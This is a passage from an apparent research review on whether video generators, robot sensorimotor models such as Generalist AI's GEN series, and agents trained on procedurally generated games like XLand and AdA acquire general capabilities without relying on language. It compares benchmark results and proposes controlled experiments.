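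Their main model was a version of the open generator Wan 2.2 trained further on videos of reasoning problems, so its results weren't zero-shot. The extra training raised Wan 2.2's score on VBVR-Bench, a collection of visual reasoning problems, from 0.371 to 0.685. Sora 2 scored 0.546, Veo 3.1 scored 0.480 and people scored 0.974. On kinds of problems not included in the extra training, Wan 2.2's score still rose from 0.329 to 0.610.

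Judging by these results, the video network probably does some of the search itself. Wan 2.2 is an open model that the researchers could run themselves, so no company's interface could have rewritten the prompts without their knowledge. And if a prompt had already contained the route, the model would have been unlikely to explore several. But the network had already learned from captions, so the results don't show that it could have acquired this ability from video alone.

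### Combining a video generator with a language model

If video generators are good at predicting what happens next and language models are better at rules and goals, combining them might work better than using either alone. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *World Models Meet Language Models*. They wrote multiple-choice questions about what would happen after a given picture. Some pictures showed mazes or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and others came from real videos. A language model that could also process images answered the questions, and it could use a video generator called Helios to show a possible future.

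Access to the video generator Helios didn't always help Gemini 3 Flash. When the model could choose, it often didn't use Helios, even on problems where a simulation would have been useful. When it had to use Helios every time, its accuracy could fall because some of the videos were convincing but wrong.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to decide when to request a video, whether to believe it and how much weight to give it. During training, a second model compared these decisions with the real outcome.

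| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Puzzles | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training, no videos | 33.2% | 39.8% |
| Trained on worked examples | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Also trained to judge its decisions | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| As above, but must request a video every time | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| As above, but without the check on each video | 65.3% | 64.8% |

The last two rows each remove one part of the full method. The full method requested videos for 42.5% of questions, and the version trained only on worked examples requested them for 23%. Because both versions used video, the improvement of about ten points measures better use of the generator more than the value of video itself.

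Zhou and colleagues describe the video generator and language model in their system as complementary. The generator shows a possible future, but the language model formulates the problem, rejects bad videos and chooses the answer. A text-free system would need another way to do those jobs. The V-JEPA 2 robot planner does a simple version of them when it compares predicted results with a picture of the goal, but that comparison couldn't answer a question such as how many times a route turns left.

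### Turning a generator into a general vision model

A generator may also have learned things that written prompts don't bring out. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to color a scene by depth, it could do little more than separate the foreground from the background. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports much better results from training a generator further.

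GenCeption is based on the video generator Wan 2.1. It takes a clean video as input, rather than noise, and produces an answer in one pass. The answer is usually another video, such as one in which brightness represents depth. A written prompt selects the task, so a single model can outline objects and estimate depth and camera movement. Most of the extra training used 7,500 computer-generated videos of people, but the model also worked on real footage, including videos of animals and robots.

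The researchers compared Wan 2.1 with two kinds of model that had learned from video without captions. They trained each one on the same 7,500 videos and measured its average depth error as a share of the true distance.

| Starting model | Parameters | Captions in earlier training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | No | 28.1% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 0.6 billion | No | 17.5% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | No | 15.4% |
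| Wan 2.1 | 1.3 billion | Yes | 12.2% |
| Wan 2.1 | 14 billion | Yes | 9.3% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Wan 2.1 has an advantage because it learned to generate video. But the models also differ in size, training data and exposure to captions, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters most. The V-JEPA model was smaller than V-JEPA 2's encoder and less than half the size of the smaller Wan. VideoMAE V2 learned by filling in hidden pixels, and its largest version was only about three percentage points behind the smaller Wan. So captions may not matter much for judging depth.

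Language probably matters more when the task itself involves words. GenCeption can outline an object that a user describes in a phrase. On one difficult test of this, it scored 69.0, while the specialized model SAM 3 scored 57.5 when combined with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The researchers also report that GenCeption matched leading specialized models with 7 to 500 times less training data. Their figures for depth suggest a range of about 70 to 490 times. GenCeption used 1.23 million frames, compared with about 86 million for D4RT and 600 million for VGGT-Ω, both specialized models. Its average error was 7.1%, between D4RT's 8.2% and VGGT-Ω's 6.7%. GenCeption's frame count covers only its extra training, not the video Wan 2.1 had already learned from. The version of GenCeption in this comparison also had 14 billion parameters, while the specialized models had about a billion each.

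GenCeption strengthens the case that video generators learn a lot about the visual world. It doesn't show that they can reason about anything else, because all of its tasks involve describing what is in a video.

### How to separate video from language

Two studies have varied the text that a video generator receives. One, StrucPhysVideo, varied the captions used in training and tested the models on Physics-IQ Verified, which measures whether generated videos follow real physics. One model's score rose from 24.8% to 31.0% and another's from 37.9% to 43.9%. The paper presents these results as evidence that its structured, physics-focused captions help.

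*PhysVid* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Its developers started with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan, which scored 0.240 on a test of physical common sense. Further training with ordinary captions raised the score to 0.287, and adding descriptions of the physics in each part of a video raised it only to 0.292. The score reached 0.317 when the developers also used descriptions of incorrect physics to steer the model away from mistakes as it generated each video.

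These experiments show that better text can improve the physics in generated videos, but both started with models already trained on captions. Nobody seems to have published a cleaner test that trains two otherwise identical generators from scratch, one with captions and one without.

The generator trained without captions couldn't follow a written request, so the researchers would need to give both models their tasks another way. They could train each one briefly on silent videos of solved mazes, then test it on larger mazes, irregular mazes and puzzles of a different kind. If both did equally well, captions would mainly be a convenient way to give instructions. If only the model trained with captions could solve the new puzzles, language would have contributed to the reasoning.

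A third generator could learn from the same captions without a pretrained text encoder. Comparing it with the captioned generator that has one would show how much of the performance comes from the captions and how much from what the encoder had learned from other text. Running each test with and without a prompt rewriter would measure the rewriter's contribution separately.

A cheaper first step would be to give a model that has never learned from captions the same extra training that nearly doubled Wan 2.2's score on VBVR-Bench. Toto, the text-free video predictor, could be a starting point, although it is much smaller than Wan 2.2 and works with low-resolution frames. If it failed, its size could be the reason, but a large improvement on unfamiliar puzzles would be hard to attribute to language.

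## Can robot and body-movement data produce a general model?

A video generator can show a hand twisting the lid off a jar, but it doesn't produce the commands a robot would need to do the same. Sensorimotor data include the movements, so a model can learn which ones lead to which results. The data also mostly record people or robots trying to get something done, and Levine thinks purpose makes experience informative.

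### From camera images to movements

At each step, a robot model receives camera images, readings of the robot's own position and usually a written instruction. It returns a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. GEN-1.5, the latest model from Generalist AI, takes in up to 30 seconds of video along with other sensor readings and language, and its output controls the robot 100 times a second.

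Models represent movement as numbers. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes each hand by the poses of its wrist and five fingertips. Each pose takes three numbers for position and six for orientation, so two hands with six poses each make a list of 108 numbers. The paper's models predict 32 of these lists at a time. The same format can describe human and robot hands, so one model can learn from both.

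Often more than one movement would work. If a vase stands between the robot and a cup, the robot can reach around it on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes knocks over the vase. Many robot models avoid averaging by generating movements the way video generators make video, by starting with noise and removing it in steps. Different starting noise can lead to the left route or the right one. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-VLA* (2026) uses the same training formula as StrucPhysVideo, but with an action chunk in place of the video clip. The network receives camera images, the instruction and a written description of the robot instead of a caption and first frame.

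### Inheriting a language model or starting from scratch

Engineers build a vision-language-action model by attaching a network that produces movements, often called an action expert, to a model already trained on images and text. Qwen-VLA combines a base model of about 4 billion parameters with an action expert of 1.15 billion. If someone asks the robot for a toy duck, the base model can recognize one even if no robot recording includes a duck.

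The Qwen Team chose this design because the base model can already find the object that a phrase refers to, follow instructions in many languages and reason through several steps. Training on robot data could damage these abilities. The action expert starts with random parameters, and its early errors send misleading corrections back into the language model. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers of π0.5 blocked those corrections and kept training the language model on images and text. The Qwen Team first trained the action expert separately, then included images with text in later training to prevent forgetting.

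Generalist AI instead trained its GEN models on physical experience from the start. If they match or beat models built on pretrained language models, that would be good evidence that physical skill doesn't depend on web text.

### GEN-0 and scaling laws for robots

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, released in November 2025, describes 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces, over 750 times as much as *DROID*. The company trained models on different amounts of these data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. For a given set of tasks, the error followed

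L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where L is the error in predicting the next action, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the first stage of training, and D_c and α are constants. More data reduced the error on all 16 sets. It also raised success rates on real robots, in comparisons where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching.

Generalist uses the formula to forecast how well a model would handle clothes after a billion recorded sequences. This forecast is risky because the formula has no equivalent of L∞, the error that no amount of data can remove. People do the same job in different ways, so no model can predict every movement perfectly, and the curve must flatten somewhere.

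Model size also mattered. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept learning. Generalist calls this a phase transition. It connects the result to Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are harder for computers than abstract reasoning, because language models have shown similar stalling at a much smaller size, about 10 million parameters. Three sizes are too few to distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual change. But if physical skill does need larger models, experiments with small text-free models may underestimate what larger ones could learn.

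Yuan and colleagues found smaller gains, and not on every measure. They tested one model built on a vision-language model and another built on a video generator, keeping the robot data fixed and varying the amount of first-person human recordings from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. With all the recordings, the error in predicting how a real robot's wrists would move from place to place was about a fifth lower than with 1% of them, for both models. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger positions didn't consistently improve.

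They suspect that human and robot hands differ too much, and that errors in tracking people's fingers add to the problem. Generalist AI partly avoids this by having people use handheld grippers, which resemble a robot's more closely. Its much larger dataset may also help, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### What GEN-1 added

GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Its first stage of training used only recordings of people, so with about an hour of robot data per task, it had to learn the task and the robot's body together. Generalist reports these success rates:

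| Task | GEN-0 design, no earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns of results show that earlier physical experience helps a lot. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had more data and computation, learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, and used new methods for running the model. Generalist says that some tasks it tried didn't reach 99%, so the table shows some of its better results.

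GEN-1 could also recover from accidents. When a washer slipped in its gripper, it might put the washer down and pick it up again, push it against a slot to turn it, or use the other hand. This flexibility is more relevant to generality than a high success rate, because a conventional factory machine can repeat one job reliably.

### Learning a task from one demonstration

GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that movement data can produce a general way of learning. A person teaches it a task by performing the task once with handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The recording of what the grippers sensed and how they moved goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the rest of the memory holds what the robot is sensing now. The model then predicts the next movements without any change to its parameters.

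The model's training data contained only continuous stretches of activity, never a demonstration followed by a jump to a new attempt. Generalist AI suggests that the model may have learned to copy demonstrations by training on repetitive work. In a recording of someone packing 50 boxes, a model can predict how the person will pack the 30th box more accurately if it draws on the way they packed the first 29. Language models may have acquired in-context learning in a similar way, from repeated patterns in text.

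Across ten tasks, including opening zippers and taking money out of wallets, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration. Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) raised this to 83%. Those steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests the model already had most of the necessary skills.

It could also combine skills. Given one recording of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and worked out the movements in between. A demonstration recorded in a simulator also worked as a guide for a real robot, even though the training data included no simulations. After brief training on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, a robot given a banana swept with that. When given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl.

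The significance of these results depends on how unfamiliar the tasks were. Generalist AI says it didn't deliberately add the test tasks to the training data, but doesn't explain how it chose the ten. People in homes and warehouses often open jars and zippers, so the recordings probably include similar actions. The company compares this kind of learning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows." For the dustpan task, it searched about 1.9 million scenes and found nothing very similar, which is better evidence that the task was unfamiliar.

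The company also doesn't give a success rate for the same tasks without a demonstration. The robot might sometimes succeed without one, because there is an obvious thing to do with a closed jar. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference an obvious goal can make. On a set of simulated tasks where the same scene could have several goals, the paper's robot model succeeded 95.8% of the time with instructions and 9.2% without. On another set, where each scene made the goal obvious, removing the instructions slightly improved its performance.

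A better test of GEN-1.5 would use the same jar with different demonstrations, such as removing the lid, sliding the jar to the left or turning it upside down. If the robot did the right thing each time, it must have worked out what to do from the demonstration. Having outsiders choose the tasks after training would make it harder for the company to favor tasks it expected the robot to complete.

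### How much language did the GEN models learn from?

The GEN models don't appear to be built on a language model, but they may still have learned from text. The recordings used for GEN-0 have written labels, which Generalist uses to search them, and its scaling experiments included further training on tasks with written instructions. GEN-1.5 accepts language as an input. Generalist doesn't say in its announcements whether it used the labels in the first stage of training, or whether the network that processes instructions had already been trained on other text.

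A demonstration can show GEN-1.5 what to do without words, and Generalist AI says it gave the model no language guidance in the dustpan test. But labels could still have helped the model organize its skills during training. To find out, the company could train a second model on the same recordings with every label and instruction removed, then repeat the one-demonstration tests. If the score stayed near 59%, that would mean the ability to learn from a demonstration depends little on those labels and instructions.

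### Does a pretrained language model make a better robot?

Robot models usually perform much worse without earlier training on images and text. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compares three models that start from a vision-language model with versions that start from random parameters. On a simulated robot test, the pretrained versions scored 47% to 55%, while the others scored 14% to 18%. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports substantially worse results on every benchmark when training starts from random parameters.

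But starting from random parameters removes what the model had learned about both images and language. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the pretrained model too much made it less useful for robots, but this result does not separate the two kinds of knowledge either, since the useful knowledge could be mostly visual.

Chen, Yang and colleagues built a model with only 49 million parameters, using a visual encoder, DINOv2, that learned from images without labels. The model scored 97.0% on LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks, compared with 96.9% for π0.5, which has 3.3 billion parameters. Replacing DINOv2 with a randomly initialized encoder reduced the score to 78.1%. A good visual encoder can therefore provide much of the benefit that people might attribute to a language model.

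Their model did include a small text encoder to read instructions, and the team tested it only on the kinds of tasks it was trained on. A language model's knowledge should matter more when a robot meets unfamiliar objects or requests. Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. On RoboTwin, a simulated test for two-armed robots, Chen, Yang and colleagues list π0.5 at 43.0%, while the Qwen Team lists it at 82.7%.

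### Teaching words and movements separately

A typical robot recording has hundreds of images but only one instruction, so a model can learn to follow the images and ignore the words. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving a robot model a direction such as "move upward" with an image from a recording of the opposite movement. The model moved in the stated direction 35% of the time, compared with 98% when the image matched the instruction.

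To strengthen the connection between words and movements, researchers divided *DROID* recordings into 33,116 short segments and gave each a description. They first trained a model to predict the movements from the descriptions and the robot's position, without images. They then trained it on the test tasks with images and compared it with models whose first stage of training was different.

| First stage of training | Real robot | MetaWorld (simulated) | LIBERO (simulated) |
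|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 69.7% | 92.9% |
| Words, movements and images | 48.3% | 79.8% | 94.4% |
| Words and movements only | 81.7% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| A mixture of both kinds | 83.3% | 87.5% | 95.8% |

The very large gain on the real robot comes partly from the choice of tasks. In one task, the robot had to press one of four buttons, and only the instruction identified which one, so a model that gave more weight to words had a large advantage. The smaller gains in simulation are probably a better guide to the benefit on ordinary tasks.

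The Qwen Team also trained its action expert on text and movements before adding images. Success on one simulated test rose from 60.9% without this stage to 71.1% with a suitable mixture of data from real robots and simulations, but fell to 51.0% with real data alone. Words seem to help by grouping similar movements, such as lifting a cup and lifting a book, but the training data need to cover enough different movements.

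Xu and colleagues did the reverse and hid the words first. They describe the robot's choice of movement as

p(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) · p(ℓ | v, a)

where a is the movement, v is what the robot sees and ℓ is the instruction. The first factor on the right is how likely the movement is in this scene before anyone gives an instruction. The second is how well the instruction fits that movement. Suppose a cup and a spoon are on a table and the robot is equally likely to reach for either. The instruction "pick up the spoon" fits one movement much better than the other, so it settles the choice.

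In the first stage, the action expert learned movements from images alone. In the second, Xu and colleagues added instructions and trained the whole system. In a simulated test with unfamiliar objects, the two-stage model had a success rate of 84%, compared with 56% for training on everything together. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, the two-stage model succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, compared with 16 for π0.5.

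A robot can thus learn to move before it learns what instructions mean, and may follow new instructions better as a result. This fits the idea that language is mainly a way to tell a capable model what to do. But the action expert got its visual information from a model trained on images and text, so language still influenced the first stage indirectly.

Repeating the experiment with visual information from DINOv2 or V-JEPA 2 would remove most of what the model inherits from text. V-JEPA 2 has already guided a robot arm without text instructions, so the first stage seems feasible. The important comparison would be how well each version performed with new objects and tasks.

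### Robots built on video generators

Engineers can also start with a video generator and train it to control a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results world-action models, because they predict both what the robot will see and what it should do. In Wang, Huang and colleagues' *OpenWAM* (2026), the training error is a weighted sum:

λ_v × (error in the predicted video) + λ_a × (error in the predicted movements)

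If a robot pulls a drawer handle, the model has to predict both how the arm will move and that the drawer will open. Training on such predictions pushes the model to learn the consequences of the robot's actions.

*mimic-video* (2025) argues that video is a better starting point because the images and text used to train vision-language models are static. It reports that its model needs a tenth as much robot data as a conventional vision-language-action model. *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence* (Chen, 2025) similarly argues that words can't fully express movement and that robot models should be based on video.

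Neither design consistently outperformed the other in tests. The table combines results from Chen, Yang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, the Qwen Team and *Faster-WAM* (2026).

| Simulated test | Built on a vision-language model | Built on a video generator |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO: familiar tasks | π0.5 96.9% | Cosmos Policy 98.5% |
| RoboCasa-GR1: kitchen tasks | Yuan and colleagues' model 43.8% | Yuan and colleagues' model 45.4% |
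| LIBERO-Plus: altered scenes and instructions | π0.5 85.7% | LingBot-VA 69.5% |
| DOMINO: moving objects | Qwen-VLA 26.6% | LingBot-VA 24.1% |

The kitchen comparison controls best for training data, and its two models differed by about 4 successes in 240 attempts. But even there, the starting vision-language model had 4 billion parameters and the starting video generator had 14 billion. Yuan and colleagues also found that the video-based model made better predictions when human data were scarce, while the vision-language-based model gained more from additional data.

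On LIBERO-Plus, LingBot-VA fell furthest behind π0.5 when the background or camera position changed. The two did about equally well when the instructions changed, so a weaker grasp of language doesn't explain the difference. π0, an earlier vision-language-action model, scored 53.6%, well below LingBot-VA. Training methods and data probably matter more than whether the model started with text or video.

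Success rates can also hide differences in behavior. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that video-based models often moved the target object further towards its goal and disturbed other objects less. The study compared existing models in simulation, so it can't show that predicting video caused the difference.

None of this evidence compares models that learned with language to models that learned without it. The video generators learned from captions, and the robot models built on them usually take language instructions. For example, DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), passes each instruction through a text encoder.

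In one experiment, Wang, Huang and colleagues removed some of the language inherited from pretraining by giving the video network random parameters. They then compared several visual encoders. After they compressed the encoders' output, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2.1, which learn without captions, did better than the encoder from the image generator FLUX.2. The robot still received written instructions, but this is more evidence that its visual knowledge doesn't have to come from language.

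### From new objects to new kinds of work

Robot models now handle new objects fairly well. After training on demonstrations with a two-armed robot, Qwen-VLA succeeded 76.9% of the time with unfamiliar objects and 80.8% with unfamiliar backgrounds or lighting. GEN-1.5 could open cups and bottles after brief training on jars.

New tasks are much harder. The Qwen Team trained a version of the model on recordings of simple pick-and-place tasks, then tested it on six unfamiliar tasks in simulation. It succeeded 32.0% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for π0.5. Its training recordings included green blocks being stacked on yellow ones, but it stacked yellow on green only 22.9% of the time. It put a carrot in front of a plate only 4.2% of the time, even though it was built on a language model that could presumably define "in front of".

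Moving a model to a new body is easier than it used to be. GEN-1 adapted from human recordings to a robot with an hour of robot data. GEN-1.5 could sometimes copy the movements of a person's bare hands after watching them through the robot's cameras. Qwen-VLA can control different robots when the written description in its prompt is changed, although its training data covered many kinds of robot. Detailed finger movement remains an exception, as Yuan and colleagues' results show.

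Besides handling objects, Qwen-VLA can follow written directions through unfamiliar indoor spaces. It succeeded 57.5% of the time on one simulated test and 59.6% on another. But its training included navigation recordings, so it didn't learn to navigate from handling objects. It can also answer questions about images, but its base model could already do that.

The GEN models are a better test of what physical experience can teach, because they don't appear to inherit such abilities. They provide evidence for three of Burnell and colleagues' faculties: producing movement, learning from a demonstration and solving unexpected problems. The video-only models provided little evidence for these. However, Generalist AI's published tasks all involve handling objects, and GEN-1.5's 30 seconds of memory would make it hard for the model to keep track of a long project. Nothing the company has released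 shows the model doing mathematics or planning an experiment.

GEN-1.5 could attempt some abstract problems without words. A person could place two blocks beside two cups, then three blocks beside three cups, and see whether the robot puts out seven blocks when given seven cups. The movements are easy for a robot that can pick up a block, so success with several rules like this one would show that it had learned something more general than how to handle objects.

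## Do agents trained across generated games handle unfamiliar tasks?

A robotics company needs real boxes to record people packing them, whereas a simulation can generate a million boxes, change what counts as packing and reset the room after every attempt. If general capability comes from practicing a wide variety of tasks, simulation may be the easiest way to get it without text. But it is hard to make the practice varied enough. Researchers first varied a game's levels, then its goals and rules, and some now train agents on many different games.

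### Why an agent memorizes a single game

Risi and Togelius (2019) point out in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* that the Atari games often used to train agents have fixed levels and very little randomness. An agent can therefore learn to press right for two seconds, jump and press right again without learning what a pit is.

On N training levels, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π (the agent's way of choosing actions) that maximizes

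(1/N) Σ R(π, ℓᵢ)

where R(π, ℓᵢ) is the reward the policy earns on level ℓᵢ. With one level, a memorized list of button presses can earn the maximum, so an agent that recognizes pits has no advantage. With 10,000 levels, the agent would have to store 10,000 lists, and it becomes easier to learn to recognize pits.

Procedural generation can supply those levels. Game designers used it long before AI researchers did, often to save space. The 1984 game *Elite* fitted thousands of planets into 64 kilobytes of memory by recreating each star system from a stored number whenever the player arrived.

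Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI measured how many levels an agent must train on to play new levels as well as familiar ones (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Their benchmark, Procgen, has 16 simple games in which a program varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

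In another experiment, the levels came in a fixed order, and agents went back to the start whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Procgen showed that an agent can learn to play a game rather than memorize its levels. But Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so their results don't show whether skill at one game helps with another.

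### XLand varies the goals too

DeepMind's XLand agents had to handle new goals as well as new levels. A task in XLand combines a world, a goal for each player and the behavior of the other players. Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts for a world of 9 by 9 tiles and more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

They built the goals from about 200 statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as hold(me, purple sphere) or near(yellow sphere, black cube). Up to three statements joined by "and" make an option, and up to three options joined by "or" make a goal. The reward in state s is

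r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if statement j of option i is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only if every statement in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 if any option is satisfied. Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and see the opponent, or be near the black cube." An agent that holds the sphere with no opponent in view gets min(1, 0) = 0 from the first option. If it is also standing near the cube, the second option gives 1, so the reward is 1.

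The encoded formula functions partly like language, because researchers can state a new goal by rearranging familiar parts. It also shows the agent which things matter. During training, part of the network had to predict which statements in its goal were currently true, so it learned the designers' concepts directly instead of having to discover them.

### Choosing tasks at the edge of an agent's ability

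Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Stooke and colleagues therefore tried out each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. They used the task for training only if it passed three checks:

1. The agent rarely got a high score.
2. The agent nearly always beat the random player.
3. The random player did badly.

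In the paper's example settings, a task fails if the agent ever scores more than 450 out of 900, if the agent doesn't beat the random player by at least 2 points every time, or if the random player averages 5 or more. A task would pass if the agent scored between 40 and 200 and the random player averaged 1. If the agent later scored 500, the same task would fail and harder ones would replace it.

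The thresholds also changed during training. The team trained several agents at once, each with its own settings, and replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of better ones. Removing the task selection reduced performance on the agents' weaker games by about 65%.

The agents scored on every test task that a human could solve, but an agent only had to meet the goal for one of the 900 steps to score. A set of tasks designed by hand gives a better idea of their skill. Without any practice on these tasks, the agent averaged 39% of the 900 available points. After 30 minutes of further training on each task, it averaged 77%. An agent that started untrained averaged 9% after the same 30 minutes.

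The agent sometimes did things that its training had never required. In one test, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never came up in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. But when the researchers put a chasm in its way, it fell in and couldn't get out. It had never needed to be careful, because no training world had contained a place that an agent couldn't leave.

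### Adaptive Agent has to discover the rules

In the first version of XLand, objects always behaved in the same way. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a second version in which each game has its own rules. A rule consists of a condition and a list of new objects that appear when it is met. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. To reach the goal, the agent may have to trigger up to four rules in order. Other rules are dead ends that use up something the agent needs. The game can also hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to find out what it does.

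In a test called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that the agent needs. A typical game might go like this:

1. The agent brings two objects together, both disappear, and it can no longer win.
2. The world resets, but the agent's memory doesn't. It avoids that pair, tries another and gets the black cube.
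3. In later attempts, it goes straight to the right pair and finds a shorter route.

When the agent, called AdA, had eight attempts at a task, it did nearly as well on the last attempt as a version given extra training on the test tasks. This ability depended on the type of memory. A recurrent network, which compresses everything so far into a fixed-size summary, couldn't adapt to these tasks, but networks that could look back at individual moments did much better.

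DeepMind selected AdA's training tasks partly by estimating its regret on each one:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

Regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score, is zero if the agent has mastered the task or if the task is impossible, since the best possible score is then zero too. High regret therefore identifies tasks that are possible but that the agent can't do yet. Nobody knows the best possible score for billions of tasks, so the researchers estimated regret from signals such as errors in the agent's predictions. They used only the agent's last attempt at each task, which favored tasks it still did badly after some practice.

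On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, extra attempts improved AdA's score more than 80% of the time. AdA also kept pace with people on most of 30 hand-designed tasks, although lag in the game may have lowered the human scores.

One exception was a task that required using one object as a tool to move another. People could solve it, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations helped AdA a lot on some tasks but couldn't make up for gaps in what it had practiced.

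### Ten thousand levels with one rule

In a hypothetical example, a program generates 10,000 mazes, each with different walls, a locked door, and a red key and a blue key in random places. The red key always opens the door. An agent trained on these mazes learns to find the red key and take it to the door, and it does equally well in a new maze from the same program. If a designer then builds a maze in which the blue key opens the door, the agent still carries the red key to the door and stays there.

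The agent trained on 10,000 layouts, but the rule about keys was the same in all of them. Checking whether the red key works would have slowed it down in every training maze without any benefit, so training on another million mazes from the same program wouldn't help.

| What the program varies | What the agent can learn | What it still has no reason to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | To find the red key in any maze | To check which key opens the door |
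| Layout, and the color of the door and its matching key | To match the key to the door | To try keys when the colors don't match |
| Layout, and a hidden choice of key, with several attempts | To try each key and remember which one worked | To open the door without a key |

If only one of six keys works and an agent isn't told which, it can find the right one in 3.5 tries on average by trying them in random order without repeating any. Searching like this is a much more general skill than fetching the red key, and it is roughly what AdA learned. But the designers had to vary which key worked before an agent could learn to search for it.

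The same limit applies to AdA at a higher level. Its 10⁴⁰ possible tasks combine objects, relations and rules in different ways, but all the rules take the same form. Their conditions describe only how things are arranged at one moment, so a rule such as "the cube appears ten seconds after you leave the room" is impossible, and AdA could master every task without learning to consider a delay.

Agents can also fail in ordinary games when the rules change slightly. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 2018 experiments in which agents that had learned an Atari game could fail when researchers switched it to another of its built-in modes.

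Web text comes from billions of people writing about whatever concerned them, and no single program has come close to generating as wide a range of problems.

### More physics and learned simulators

Kinetix, which researchers at the University of Oxford released in 2024, replaces XLand's objects with two-dimensional machines made of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. A program generates tens of millions of these machines, a much greater variety than XLand offers, but the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent therefore doesn't need to be told what to do, even in code. After training, the agent could solve some human-designed tasks without any practice on them, and training it further on a new task worked better than starting from scratch.

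Dreamer 4, from 2025, learns its simulation instead of needing a programmer to write it. Danijar Hafner and two colleagues trained a world model on recordings of Minecraft, then had an agent practice inside the model's predictions. The agent learned to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without practicing in the real game. A learned simulator could in principle cover anything that people have recorded, but this agent practiced only in a simulation of Minecraft.

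Describing an earlier version, DreamerV3, as general can mislead, because only its training method was general. It used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, but Luo, Li and colleagues note that it learned a separate model and policy for each, so no single agent could do all the tasks.

### Learning from recordings of people playing

Commercial games offer far more variety than any one generator, and people have uploaded huge numbers of recordings of their play. Most of these recordings don't show which buttons the player pressed, so for *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used videos in which players display a picture of their gamepad with the pressed buttons lit up. They trained a network to read the buttons, then covered the picture so that their game-playing model couldn't copy from it. After filtering, they had 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games.

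The model, NitroGen, has 500 million parameters and predicts the next 16 steps of button presses and joystick movements from a single frame. It could complete some tasks in a wide range of games without training specific to any of them.

To test transfer, the researchers did the same experiment for each of two games. They left the game out of the training data, then fine-tuned the model on it and compared it with an identical network trained on that game alone. The earlier training improved the average success rate by 10% in one game and 25% in the other. These are relative gains, so an improvement from 40% to 50% would count as 25%.

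In the second game, a 3D role-playing game, NitroGen's earlier training helped more with skills common to many games than with those specific to this one. With 30 hours of data from the new game, earlier training improved performance by 52% on combat and 25% on navigation, but by only 5% on tasks based on the game's own mechanics.

The final model also has no memory of earlier attempts, because using more than one past frame brought no benefit in training. Unlike AdA, it therefore can't work out a hidden rule by trial and error. It takes no written instructions, but it isn't entirely text-free, because its image encoder, SigLIP 2, was trained on captioned images.

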